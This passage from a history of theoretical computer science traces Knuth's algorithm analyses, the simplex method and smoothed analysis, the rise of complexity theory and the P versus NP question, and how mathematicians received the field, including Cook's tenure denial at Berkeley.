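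These results could surprise mathematicians who had no interest in computers, because multiplication and linear equations were old parts of mathematics. One of the century's leading mathematicians had himself asked the question about multiplication.

### Knuth's exact counts

Knuth wrote his 1963 doctoral thesis on algebra and finite geometry, but he had been programming since 1957, the year he began to study higher mathematics. In *Algorithms in Modern Mathematics and Computer Science*, Knuth (1980) remembers being a mathematician in one building and a programmer in another, "as if I had a split personality".

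In the summer of 1962 Knuth spent a day or two analyzing a common way of storing records. The program computes an address from the record's name and, if that place is taken, tries the following places until it finds an empty one. He worked out how many tries this takes. In a large table that is 90 per cent full, finding a stored record takes about 5.5 tries on average. At the time the work seemed to him "merely an application of combinatorial mathematics" to a programming problem, and he did not think that he had brought his two subjects together.

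That remark points to a weakness in the subject's claim to mathematicians' respect. Karatsuba had discovered something new about multiplication, whereas an analysis like this one applies known mathematics to a program. Knuth in effect answered this by analysing algorithms on such a scale, and so exactly, that the mathematics became interesting in itself. He began *The Art of Computer Programming* in 1962 and published its first three volumes in 1968, 1969 and 1973. They were a large part of the reason he won the Turing Award in 1974. *Applying Mathematics and Computer Science to Everyday Life* (Douglas, 2020) quotes the award citation.

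Quicksort, a sorting method that Tony Hoare published in 1961, shows what such an analysis looks like. The program picks one item of the list, the pivot, and compares it with each of the others. It puts the smaller items before the pivot and the larger ones after it, then sorts each part in the same way. Let C<sub>n</sub> be the average number of comparisons for n different items when every initial order is equally likely. The first round takes n − 1 comparisons. The pivot is equally likely to end up in any position, so the part before it has 0, 1, ..., n − 1 items with equal probability, and so does the part after it. Therefore

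C<sub>n</sub> = n − 1 + (2/n)(C<sub>0</sub> + C<sub>1</sub> + ... + C<sub>n−1</sub>).

Every earlier value appears in this equation, which makes it awkward to use. To get rid of most of them, multiply it by n, write down the same equation for n − 1, and subtract. This leaves

nC<sub>n</sub> = (n + 1)C<sub>n−1</sub> + 2(n − 1).

Now divide by n(n + 1). The last term becomes 2(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)), which equals 4/(n + 1) − 2/n, so

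C<sub>n</sub>/(n + 1) = C<sub>n−1</sub>/n + 4/(n + 1) − 2/n.

Each value of C<sub>n</sub>/(n + 1) is the previous one plus two simple fractions. Adding these up from the start gives

C<sub>n</sub> = 2(n + 1)H<sub>n</sub> − 4n,

where H<sub>n</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n is the n-th harmonic number. Harmonic numbers grow like the natural logarithm, so quicksort makes about 2n ln n comparisons on average. For a thousand items the formula gives about 10,986. The worst case is n(n − 1)/2, or 499,500, and a program that always takes the first item as its pivot meets it when the list is already in order. Lists in real use are often nearly in order, so a programmer who relied on the average without checking the assumption behind it could be badly disappointed.

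Euclid's algorithm, which is more than two thousand years old, leads further into pure mathematics. It finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by dividing the larger by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero. For 60 and 42 the remainders are 18, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6 after three divisions. Gabriel Lamé had shown in 1844 that the worst case occurs for neighbouring numbers in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. One such pair, 832,040 and 514,229, takes 28 divisions.

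The average number of divisions is harder to find. If one number is n and the other is a random smaller number, it is approximately (12 ln 2/π²) ln n, or 0.843 ln n. We can see roughly where the π comes from. At each division, let x be the smaller number divided by the larger. The product of these ratios is the final divisor divided by n, because the intermediate numbers cancel, so the values of −ln x add up to about ln n. Carl Friedrich Gauss had found that, for a random starting ratio, x settles into a distribution with density 1/((1 + x) ln 2). The average of −ln x under that distribution is π²/(12 ln 2), or about 1.19, and dividing ln n by this average gives the number of divisions.

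Turning the argument into a proof took serious number theory, which Hans Heilbronn supplied in 1969 and John Dixon in 1970. Heilbronn presented his theorem as one about continued fractions and may not have had computers in mind. Dixon's paper, *The number of steps in the Euclidean algorithm*, appeared in the *Journal of Number Theory*. Finding the algorithm's running time was itself a problem in pure mathematics.

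### The case to the mathematicians

In 1970 Knuth gave an invited talk on the analysis of algorithms at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Nice. He showed that fast multiplication makes it possible to find the greatest common divisor of two n-digit numbers in O(n (log n)<sup>5</sup> log log n) steps, whereas Euclid's method with ordinary arithmetic takes on the order of n². The problem suited that audience, since everyone there knew it and few would have expected a new result about it.

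Knuth wrote *Computer Science and Its Relation to Mathematics* (1974) for a wider readership, in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. He defined computer science as the study of algorithms. He thought that mathematics dealt more with theorems, infinite processes and fixed relationships, and computer science more with algorithms, finite constructions and changing relationships. He also argued that people do not really understand something until they can teach it to a computer, because a computer cannot fill in a vague step. The Mathematical Association of America gave the article one of its awards for exposition. The award shows that mathematicians liked reading about the subject, though it is harder to get them to work on it.

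Knuth returned to the comparison in a 1979 talk in Soviet Uzbekistan, which he published the next year. He wanted to know whether good mathematicians think differently from computer scientists, and why logicians and, to a lesser extent, combinatorialists took more interest in computing than their colleagues did. To find out what good mathematicians do, he took nine books from his shelf, mostly his old textbooks, and studied the first result on page 100 of each. He chose all the books before looking and did not let himself drop any. For each result, he asked what abilities a program would need to discover it.

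Knuth concluded that mathematical thinking was not a single thing. He found nine kinds of reasoning in the sample, among them manipulating formulas, generalizing and reasoning about infinity, and different results used different mixtures. Most of the nine were also common in computer science; the main exception was reasoning about infinity. He found nothing in the books quite like the idea of a process with a changing state. For example, the instruction n := n + 1 tells a computer to increase n by one, but it makes no sense as an equation. When he rewrote the talk for the *Monthly* in 1985, he added that the mathematicians ignored how much work their constructions would take.

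This is very weak as a survey. Knuth was the only judge, one of the nine books was his own, and he described algorithmic thinking from his own impressions without sampling any books on computer science. But one of his examples is good evidence for the claim in his *Monthly* article. In his book on constructive analysis, Errett Bishop proves that something exists only by showing how to find it. When Knuth rewrote one of the book's proofs as a computer program, he noticed that one of Bishop's corollaries fails for a space with only one point. The mistake was easy to repair, but people can easily miss that kind of mistake when reading a proof in the ordinary way.

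### Theorems that misled programmers

Knuth was much less encouraging at a congress of logicians and philosophers of science in Bucharest in 1971. In *The Dangers of Computer-Science Theory*, Knuth (1973) said that people had misapplied theory since the beginning, and gave examples of the damage caused by relying on a theorem for more than it proved.

One of Knuth's examples was about random numbers, which programs commonly produced by multiplying the previous number by a fixed multiplier and keeping the remainder after division by m. The first real theorem about these sequences implied that a multiplier near the square root of m makes the correlation between successive numbers almost zero. Programmers changed their generators accordingly, and Knuth called the result catastrophic. The correlation was close to zero over the whole sequence only because it was nearly +1 over one half and nearly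 −1 over the other, and almost any other multiplier would have been better.

He complained that IBM was still supplying a "horrible" generator as standard for its System/360 computers, with multiplier 2<sup>16</sup> + 3 and m = 2<sup>31</sup>. The square of this multiplier is 2<sup>32</sup> + 6(2<sup>16</sup> + 3) − 9, and 2<sup>32</sup> leaves no remainder when divided by m. So every number in the sequence is six times the one before it minus nine times the one before that, apart from multiples of m. If a program uses successive triples of these numbers as coordinates of points in a cube, all the points lie on just 15 parallel planes.

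Knuth (1991) still argued in *Theory and practice* that the most important work in computer science is both theoretical and practical, so he was not asking people to give up theory.

### The simplex method

Worst-case analysis can also make a good algorithm look bad. The standard example is the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented for linear programming. Linear programming means finding the largest value of some quantity, such as profit, under constraints such as limited supplies, where all the formulas are linear. With d variables, the constraints mark out a region with flat sides in d-dimensional space, and in all ordinary cases the best value, if there is one, occurs at a corner. The simplex method moves from corner to neighbouring corner, improving the value, until no neighbour is better. A pivot rule determines which neighbour comes next. Bach and Huiberts (2025) note in *Optimal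 Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that in practice the number of steps has always grown roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the problem.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which the simplex method takes exponentially many steps. Each program's feasible region is a slightly squashed cube. The first variable lies between 0 and 1, and each later variable x<sub>j</sub> lies between εx<sub>j−1</sub> and 1 − εx<sub>j−1</sub>, where ε is a fixed positive number below 1/2. The goal is to maximize the last variable.

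With two variables and ε = 1/4, the corners are (0, 0), (1, 1/4), (1, 3/4) and (0, 1). The second coordinate rises from each corner to the next, so the method may visit all four, although an edge joins the first to the last. A third variable adds a second copy of the square above the first. The path can visit every corner of the lower copy, cross to the upper one and visit its corners in reverse order, with the third coordinate rising at each step. Each new variable doubles the number of corners, so with d variables the path takes 2<sup>d</sup> − 1 steps. For 50 variables and 100 constraints, that is more than 10<sup>15</sup> steps. Klee and Minty showed that, with suitable scaling, Dantzig's pivot rule follows such a path. Others later found similar examples for almost every major pivot rule.

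Users of the simplex method had no reason to abandon it, because programs like these did not turn up in their work. Theorists had to explain why. In the 1970s and 1980s they proved that, for several kinds of random program, the average number of steps is polynomial, meaning bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. But real programs have a recognizable structure that random ones lack, so an average over random programs may reveal little about real ones.

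Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed smoothed analysis in 2001 as a compromise between worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary first chooses the worst linear program it can. Small random errors, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then change every number in the constraints. The smoothed running time is the average over these errors for the worst choice of program. It approaches the worst case as σ shrinks to zero and is an ordinary average when σ is very large. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time that is polynomial in the number of variables d, the number of constraints n and 1/σ. So when the method is slow on a program, small random changes to the constraints usually make it fast.

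Their bound was O(σ<sup>−30</sup>d<sup>55</sup>n<sup>86</sup>). With 10 variables and 100 constraints, d<sup>55</sup>n<sup>86</sup> alone is 10<sup>227</sup>, while the region has at most about 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> corners, so a program could check every corner in far less time than the bound allows. The bound was useless as a prediction, but the theorem was valuable because it proved that the growth was polynomial. Bach and Huiberts have since reduced the main term to σ<sup>−1/2</sup>d<sup>11/4</sup>(log n)<sup>7/4</sup> steps and proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no pivot rule can depend less on σ.

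Even smoothed analysis may not explain why the simplex method works in practice. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) argues that Spielman and Teng's framework is a mathematical breakthrough but a doubtful scientific theory. In most real linear programs, fewer than one coefficient in a thousand is nonzero, whereas the framework's random errors make all of them nonzero. Restricting the errors to the nonzero coefficients does not solve the problem, because Klee and Minty's example with ε = 1/4 then remains slow to solve under one well-known pivot rule if the errors are small. The guarantee also improves as the errors grow, while software manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible. Finally, real coefficients can depend on one another in ways that independent errors destroy. In one standard test problem, random changes of 0.1 per cent to the coefficients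 of a single constraint make the original solution violate it by 150 per cent on average.

Bach and colleagues started instead from the software, reading textbooks, manuals and source code and interviewing developers. Real implementations rescale their input and tolerate tiny violations of the constraints, details that theorists had usually left out as uninteresting. Using assumptions based on these features, they proved that a version of the simplex method runs in polynomial time on average over small random changes that the algorithm itself makes to the bounds.

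## Complexity theory and the P versus NP question, 1959 to 1973

Kolmogorov's conjecture about multiplication was false, but it was a new kind of claim because it covered every method, including ones nobody had thought of. Computational complexity is the study of the minimum time, memory or other resources that any algorithm needs to solve a given problem.

Rabin came to the subject through a puzzle. He told Shasha that McCarthy gave it to him at IBM, in the summer after Rabin's work with Scott on finite automata. Spies returning from enemy territory must give a password, or their own border guards will shoot them. The guards will leak anything they know to the enemy. How can they recognize a returning spy?

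One solution is to pick a random 100-digit number x for each spy, square it, and give the guards only the middle 100 digits of the square. The spy gives x at the border, and the guard squares it and checks the middle digits. With four digits, x might be 5,232. Its square is 27,373,824, so the guard's number is 3738. An enemy who learns this number still has to find a four-digit number whose square has 3738 in the middle. The enemy could easily try every four-digit number, but there are far too many 100-digit numbers to try.

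The scheme works only if no shortcut exists, and Rabin realized that he could not define the difficulty of a computation, let alone prove that this one was difficult. He wanted a measure that did not depend on the method used, and compared it to the least energy needed to lift a telephone from the floor. In a 1960 report, he proved that for every computable function there is another that is harder to compute, whatever the algorithm or programming language. He could not prove that the spies' function is hard to reverse, and nobody has proved it since.

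Rabin thought it was a mistake to expect a theory of computing to come out of Shannon's information theory, as many people at the time did. Raising a 100-bit number to the hundredth power gives a number of about 10,000 bits. The result contains no more information than the original 100 bits, so information theory does not measure the work of calculating it.

### A scale of difficulty

Juris Hartmanis also tried, without success, to apply Shannon's ideas to computing. He had a doctorate in lattice theory and worked at General Electric's research laboratory in Schenectady with another mathematician, Richard Stearns. In an interview that Shustek edited for the ACM's magazine, Hartmanis recalls that they read a paper by Hisao Yamada about Turing machines that must print digits at a steady pace. Yamada had shown that such machines cannot print some computable sequences. Hartmanis and Stearns thought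 there should be a theory for every speed, not just this one.

Turing had divided infinite sequences of digits into those a machine can compute and those it cannot. *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) divided the computable ones further, by how many steps a machine needs to compute them. For a function T, a sequence belongs to the complexity class of T if some Turing machine prints its first n digits within T(n) steps, for every n. The definition also works for yes-or-no problems, where the class contains every problem that some machine can answer within T(n) steps on inputs of length n.

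Their central result, the time hierarchy theorem, is that machines with more time can solve more problems. The proof adapts the argument for the halting problem by adding a time limit. To show that some problem takes more than n² steps but not much more than n³, we define a program D as follows.

1. The input to D is the text of some program M, followed by any amount of meaningless filler. Let n be the length of the whole input.
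2. D imitates M running on this same input and counts its own steps as it goes.
3. If D reaches M's answer within n³ steps, it gives the opposite answer. If time runs out first, D answers no.

D always stops after roughly n³ steps, so the problem it solves can be solved in about that time. Suppose some program M solves the same problem within n² steps. D needs many steps to imitate each step of M, say 1,000. That number depends on M but not on the filler, so we can add filler until n is more than 1,000. The imitation then takes at most 1,000n² steps, which is less than n³, so D has time to reach M's answer and give the opposite one. M is therefore wrong on that input, so no program solves the problem within n² steps.

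Hartmanis and Stearns's method of imitating a machine could square the running time, so their theorem applied only when the larger time bound grew faster than the square of the smaller one. Stearns and Frederick Hennie soon reduced the slowdown to a logarithmic factor.

The theorem guarantees that problems of almost every degree of difficulty exist, but the ones it produces are constructed only for the proof, so a mathematician could not use it to learn whether a particular problem was hard. Hartmanis and Stearns did raise one question that number theorists might have asked, which is whether a machine can print the digits of an irrational algebraic number, such as √2, at a steady pace. It was still open decades later.

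*On the computational complexity of algorithms* appeared in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, which published Krohn and Rhodes in the same year. Publication there is weaker evidence of mathematicians' acceptance than it seems, given Hartmanis's account of how it came about. He and Stearns finished the paper in April 1963 and first sent it to the *Journal of the ACM*. They then worried that few of that journal's readers would care to study so much mathematics, and sent it to the *Transactions* instead. The Society's record classifies the paper under logic, so the editors may have accepted it, like Elgot's paper of 1961, simply as good logic.

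### Why polynomial time

In the mid-1960s Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds independently proposed a boundary for practical computation, which a scale with infinitely many degrees does not provide. They considered a computation feasible if an algorithm could do it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.

Cobham left graduate study in mathematics at Harvard for IBM without completing his doctorate. At a congress on logic in 1964, he asked whether multiplication is harder than addition. In *An Interview with Stephen Cook* (Frana, 2002), Cook, who read Cobham's paper as a student, recalls that Cobham was looking for an intrinsic measure of difficulty, something like work in physics. Cobham described the functions computable in polynomial time without mentioning machines, by starting from a few simple functions and building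 the rest through substitution and a restricted kind of recursion. Because the class can be defined both with and without machines, it is less likely to be an accident of one machine's design.

Edmonds worked at the National Bureau of Standards and had no doctorate either. He studied matching, the problem of forming as many pairs as possible when only certain pairs are allowed, and published a polynomial-time algorithm for it in the *Canadian Journal of Mathematics* in 1965. Many mathematicians would have considered the problem already solved, because there are finitely many ways to form the pairs and an algorithm can try them all. Edmonds argued that the difference between polynomial and exponential growth in running time mattered more than the difference between finite and infinite.

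People in computing had often been satisfied with a finite algorithm too. Richard Karp, who was then at IBM, gives an example in *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Richard Karp* (Papadimitriou, 2012). Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson's standard method for sending as much as possible through a network of pipes repeatedly finds a route with spare capacity and sends more along it. A route may also run backwards along a pipe, cancelling some of the earlier flow. Suppose that a source feeds two junctions, A and B, which both drain to the destination, and that each of these four pipes can carry a million units. A fifth pipe, from A to B, can carry one unit. The method can finish in two rounds by sending a million units through A and then a million through B. But if the routes keep using the fifth pipe, alternately forwards and backwards, each round adds only one unit and the method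 takes two million rounds.

Karp and Edmonds independently found that a small change to the method prevents this. If it always chooses a route with the fewest pipes, the number of rounds depends only on the layout of the network, however large the capacities are. According to the Simons Foundation's *Richard Karp*, Karp had spent years on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. When he visited Edmonds in 1967, he learned that Edmonds did not believe the problem could be solved in polynomial time. Karp called the visit the most eye-opening single day he had ever spent.

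There are three main reasons for drawing the line at polynomial time. First, faster computers help polynomial-time algorithms much more than exponential-time ones. On a machine a thousand times faster, an n³ algorithm can handle inputs ten times as long in the same time, while a 2<sup>n</sup> algorithm can handle inputs only about ten symbols longer. Second, all the ordinary kinds of computer can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so the class of problems solvable in polynomial time does not depend on the machine. Third, a polynomial-time program can call another as a subroutine and still run in polynomial time, as long as the data stay of polynomial length. A limit of n³ would have neither of the last two properties.

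Polynomial time is best understood as a definition of feasibility that makes good theorems possible and is usually a fair guide to practice. There are exceptions. An algorithm that takes n<sup>100</sup> steps is polynomial, but it needs 10<sup>100</sup> steps for an input of ten symbols, which nobody would call feasible. An algorithm that takes n × 2<sup>n/1000</sup> steps is exponential, but it needs only about ten million for an input of 10,000 symbols. The usual defence is that such cases hardly ever arise. When somebody finds a polynomial-time algorithm for a problem that people care about, the power is usually small, or others soon reduce it. This is an observation about the problems people have studied, and nobody has proved it. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems in polynomial time need about n<sup>100</sup> steps. The simplex method is exponential in the worst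 case but excellent in practice, and Edmonds himself warned against letting a rigid criterion hold back useful algorithms.

### P and NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. More exactly, when the answer for an input is yes, at least one proposed solution no longer than some fixed power of the input's length must pass the check, and when the answer is no, no proposed solution may pass.

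Karp's example is colouring a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some pairs of them. The problem is to decide whether one can colour each vertex red, blue or green so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each edge once, so the problem is in NP. Finding a colouring seems much harder. A graph with 50 vertices has 3<sup>50</sup> possible colourings, and a computer that tried a billion every second would take about 23 million years to try them all.

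The definition requires short proofs only for yes answers. A colouring proves that a graph can be coloured, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every graph that cannot be coloured.

NP stands for nondeterministic polynomial time. A Turing machine that may choose among several moves, as Rabin and Scott's automata could, can guess a solution and then check it. Rabin and Scott had proved that this kind of choice does not let finite automata recognize any more languages. The P versus NP question is whether it lets polynomial-time Turing machines solve more problems. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the proposed solution and solve the problem itself. Cook told Frana that some people think NP means "Not P", and the mistake is widespread. Even a biography of Cook by the BBVA Foundation, a Spanish body that gave him an award, wrongly describes NP problems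 as those that cannot be solved efficiently.

If P equals NP, an enemy of McCarthy's spies could quickly find a valid x. The enemy could ask whether any valid x begins with 1, whether any begins with 2, and so on, and recover the whole number digit by digit. Each of these questions is in NP, so each could be answered quickly. A proof that the enemy has no fast method would therefore also prove that P and NP are different.

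A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of every input for A into an input for B with the same answer. If B has a polynomial-time algorithm, then so does A, because we can translate A's input and run B's algorithm on the result. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore prove that P equals NP.

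It is not obvious that any NP-complete problem exists, but Cook found one in 1971. The problem, called satisfiability, comes from logic. Its input is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can be true or false. A clause such as "x or not y or z" holds if at least one of its parts is true. The task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause hold.

### Turning a computation into a formula

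Proving that satisfiability is NP-complete requires translating every problem in NP into it, including problems nobody has thought of yet. The only thing these problems have in common is that each has a machine that checks its solutions, so the translation has to work from that machine.

A Turing machine that checks proposed solutions to some problem within T steps, where T is a fixed power of n, can reach at most about T squares of its tape. A table with a row for each moment and a column for each square can therefore record everything that happens. True-or-false variables can describe this table. One is true if square s holds the symbol 0 at time t, another if the machine is scanning square s at time t, and another if the machine is in state A at time t. There are such variables for every time, square, symbol and state.

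The clauses then make sure that the variables describe a genuine run that ends in success:

- At every time, each square holds exactly one symbol, and the machine is in exactly one state and scans exactly one square.
- At the start, the tape contains the given input. The squares for the proposed solution may contain anything.
- Each row follows from the one before it by the machine's table.
- The machine accepts by time T.

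The third group of clauses makes each step of the computation follow the machine's table. Suppose the table contains the rule "in state A, scanning 0, write 1, move right and enter state B". For every time t and square s, we include the clause "the machine is not in state A at time t, or it is not scanning s at time t, or s does not hold 0 at time t, or s holds 1 at time t + 1". If the rule applies, the first three parts are false, so the fourth must be true. Two similar clauses encode the move and the new state. Further clauses require every square the machine is not scanning to stay unchanged.

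Because each step of a Turing machine affects only one square and its neighbours, every clause can be short. The number of clauses is at most a fixed power of T, so a program can write them all in polynomial time. The clauses can all be satisfied together exactly when the machine would accept some proposed solution. Any values that satisfy them also give such a solution, which can be read from the squares that were left free.

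Long clauses can also be split. For example, "a or b or c or d" can be replaced by "a or b or u" and "not u or c or d", where u is a new variable. Some value of u satisfies both new clauses exactly when at least one of the four original parts is true. Repeated splitting leaves at most three parts in each clause, and shorter clauses can be filled out by duplicating parts. Satisfiability with three-part clauses, called 3-satisfiability, is therefore NP-complete as well.

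### A reduction in full

Once one problem is known to be NP-complete, others are much easier to find. To show that a new problem in NP is complete, it is enough to reduce 3-satisfiability to it. A reduction in the other direction would only show that the new problem is no harder than 3-satisfiability.

An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The problem is to determine whether a given graph has an independent set of k vertices. It is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed set by looking at each pair.

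The reduction makes a triangle of three vertices for each clause, one vertex for each part. It then adds an edge between any two vertices that contradict each other, such as x and not x, and sets k to the number of clauses. Consider these three clauses:

| Clause | Vertices of its triangle |
| --- | --- |
| x or y or z | x<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>1</sub> |
| not x or not y or z | not-x<sub>2</sub>, not-y<sub>2</sub>, z<sub>2</sub> |
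| not x or y or not z | not-x<sub>3</sub>, y<sub>3</sub>, not-z<sub>3</sub> |

The triangles have nine edges. Six more join the contradictions:

- x<sub>1</sub> to not-x<sub>2</sub> and not-x<sub>3</sub>
- not-y<sub>2</sub> to y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>3</sub>
- not-z<sub>3</sub> to z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub>

An independent set of three vertices in this graph can contain at most one vertex from each triangle, so it must contain exactly one from each. One such set is y<sub>1</sub>, not-x<sub>2</sub> and not-x<sub>3</sub>. To get values for the variables, we make every chosen part true, so y is true, x is false, and z can be either. This is always possible because no two chosen parts contradict each other. Every clause then holds because it has a chosen part.

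Conversely, if x, y and z are all true, every clause holds, and we can pick one true part from each. Picking x<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub> and y<sub>3</sub> gives an independent set, because two true parts never contradict each other. So the graph has an independent set of three vertices exactly when all the clauses can hold at once.

The answer is no for the set of all eight clauses that contain x, y and z, each variable with or without "not", because any choice of values makes exactly one clause false. The graph has 24 vertices, and its largest independent set has seven, one short of the eight needed.

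The graph has 3m vertices for m clauses, and a program can build it by checking each pair of vertices once. A fast algorithm for independent sets would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3-satisfiability, and so for every problem in NP.

### Cook, Karp and Levin

Cook presented *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* at an ACM symposium in May 1971. He proved that every problem in NP reduces to recognizing tautologies, formulas that are true whatever values their variables take. A formula is a tautology exactly when its negation cannot be satisfied, so an algorithm for recognizing tautologies also decides satisfiability, and vice versa. His notion of reduction was looser than the one above, because it let an algorithm for A call an algorithm for B many times. He also showed that the problem is no easier when each clause is limited to three parts, and that finding one graph inside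 another is just as hard.

Cook came to the question from logic. Karp, who had moved to Berkeley in 1968, knew routing, packing and scheduling problems first-hand, having worked on the travelling salesman problem with Michael Held at IBM. He told Papadimitriou that as soon as he read Cook's paper, he was convinced that many of these problems must be universal in the same way. His 1972 paper, *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, listed 21 NP-complete problems, starting with satisfiability and linked by reductions like the one above. They included colouring a graph, packing a knapsack, scheduling jobs and finding a circuit that visits every vertex of a graph once.

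Karp's list probably did more for the subject's standing than Cook's theorem did, because people outside logic had already worked on several of its problems. Since the nineteenth century, mathematicians had been colouring graphs and looking for circuits that pass through every vertex exactly once. Cook told Frana that he had not realized how many natural problems would be NP-complete. Karp could not classify three problems: whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels, whether a number is prime, and whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. The third is essentially linear programming, which Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 to be in P.

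The concept of NP-completeness spread far beyond computing. Papadimitriou told Karp that he had once found more than 2,000 papers in physics and chemistry alone with "NP-complete" in the title or abstract. Karp wondered how many of the writers knew the definition and how many just meant "hard". NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Cook said that it is no reason not to try to solve a problem, and pointed out that programs for satisfiability had verified large parts of a microprocessor using formulas with tens of thousands of variables.

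In the Soviet Union, people working on the same question called it the problem of *perebor*, or brute-force search. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, published the two-page *Universal Sequential Search Problems* in 1973. He presented six problems that are universal for search, including satisfiability in another form, covering a set with a given number of subsets, and a kind of tiling. Levin worked independently of Cook, and studied how to find a solution rather than how to decide whether one exists. Their result is now usually called the Cook-Levin theorem.

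Levin also described a search method that is as fast as any other, apart from a constant factor. It lists all possible programs and runs them side by side, giving each half as much time as the one before it. It checks their outputs and stops when one passes. If the best program is number k in the list, the method takes about 2<sup>k</sup> times as long as running that program and checking its output. So if P equals NP, we already have a polynomial-time algorithm for finding solutions to NP problems, although 2<sup>k</sup> could be far too large for the algorithm to be practical.

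### Gödel's letter

The logician Kurt Gödel had asked a closely related question fifteen years before Cook. In 1931 he had proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements unsettled. On 20 March 1956 he wrote to von Neumann about a machine that determines whether a given formula has a proof of length n. A machine can always do this by trying every string of that length, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n. Gödel asked how fast the number of steps must grow for the best possible machine.

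Gödel thought the number of steps needed to decide whether a formula has a proof of length n might grow as slowly as n or n². If it did, he wrote, a machine could completely replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions. One would only have to choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in looking further. Turing had shown that no machine can decide whether a formula has a proof of any length, but this does not rule out a fast search for proofs of reasonable length. A machine can check a proof quickly, so Gödel's problem is in NP when the running time is measured against n, and it is also NP-complete. Gödel also asked how much one can generally improve on trying every possibility in finite combinatorial problems.

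There is no known reply, and von Neumann died in February 1957. The letter became widely known only in the late 1980s, and Hartmanis published an article about it in 1989. Gödel therefore had no influence on Cook, Karp or Levin. His letter shows that a leading mathematical logician found the question independently, through an interest in mathematical proof, before there was a subject called complexity theory. In the interview with Karp, Papadimitriou dates the letter to 1954, two years too early. Karp adds that John Nash, the game theorist, turned out to have speculated along similar lines.

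### The view from the mathematics departments

Karp finished his doctorate in 1959 and went to IBM because, as he told Papadimitriou, his interests didn't fit a mathematics department and there were no computer science departments. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009) quotes him as saying that "applicable mathematics" was not much in fashion with Harvard's mathematicians.

Rabin was head of the Hebrew University's Institute of Mathematics at 29, though he recalled that his work on computing was not the reason. The mathematicians around him had ignored his 1960 report on the difficulty of computing functions. He believes the report counted for as much as his paper with Scott when a computing society gave the two men the Turing Award in 1976.

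Hartmanis describes no such coldness. He told the interviewer that engineers received the first public talk on complexity very well in 1964. The next year he returned to Cornell, where he had once been an instructor in mathematics, as a full professor and chairman of a new computer science department. Money from the Sloan Foundation allowed the department to pay more than the mathematics department did for the same ranks. Hartmanis did not need mathematicians' approval to have a career, and by the late 1960s neither did many others in the field. Asked whether his results on finite automata or on complexity mattered more, he chose complexity at once and called the automata work, which algebraists had liked best, "parlor-type mathematics".

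Cook needed the mathematicians' approval to get tenure. He joined Berkeley's mathematics department as an assistant professor in 1966, straight from a Harvard thesis on the complexity of multiplication. Part of the thesis improved the fast multiplication method that Toom had found in Moscow. In 1969 the *Transactions* published *On the minimum computation time of functions*, which had the same title as the thesis. In 1970 the whole department voted on his tenure and turned him down.

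Berkeley's mathematicians never had the chance to consider the importance of P versus NP when they judged Cook, because he had not yet thought of NP-completeness. He told Frana that the idea came to him immediately before he gave the 1971 paper, by which time he was in Toronto. At Berkeley he was a young man with good results in a small field. Cook said he did not know what evidence the department had considered. He thought his field might have been "a little too new to be accepted in mathematics", and that Berkeley's strong group of logicians had some interest in his work, "but apparently not enough".

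Cook's best-known remark about the episode was a reply to a mistaken comparison. Frana suggested that Dijkstra had been denied tenure in Amsterdam at about the same time and had then gone to Texas, but Dijkstra was a professor in Eindhoven in 1970 and did not move to Texas until 1984. When Frana asked whether the problem was the same, Cook guessed that it was, "in the sense that the field was not completely respectable, mathematically". He said much the same on another occasion, according to the BBVA Foundation. The foundation also quotes Karp, who was in Berkeley's computer science department at the time of the vote and later wrote of "our everlasting shame", blaming himself and his colleagues for failing to persuade the mathematicians.

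The University of Toronto's *Stephen Cook*, an article about fifty years of his work, says that Toronto "enticed" Cook in 1970 with a promising young department and the chance to sail on Lake Ontario. It does not mention the vote at Berkeley. Cook told Frana that he also had an offer from Yale, and that he preferred Toronto because the city was nicer and the department better established. Toronto's attractions explain why he chose it over Yale, but he was looking for a job because Berkeley's mathematicians had not kept him.

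At Toronto, Cook at first held a joint appointment in mathematics. He was not sure that the mathematicians fully appreciated his work, but he sensed "a feeling on their part that they should", because the subject was on the rise and they ought to be involved. He had little contact with them, and after a year or two he moved entirely to computer science.

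## How P versus NP reached the mathematicians' own lists, 1970 to 2000

Berkeley's mathematicians denied Cook tenure in 1970. Thirty years later, a board of mathematicians and a physicist put P versus NP, which grew out of his 1971 paper, on a list with the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians gave several signs of acceptance in between, but the earliest ones required very little of them.

*Mathematical Reviews* created its main heading for theoretical computer science at about the time of the Berkeley vote. The journal went from 37 headings in 1940 to 60 in 1970, and the other new ones included game theory and operations research. It also reviewed mathematical work in astronomy, biology and economics. The new heading shows that people were publishing enough theorems about computing to need a place for them, but it is poor evidence that mathematicians in other fields admired those theorems.

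### The National Science Foundation's theory programme

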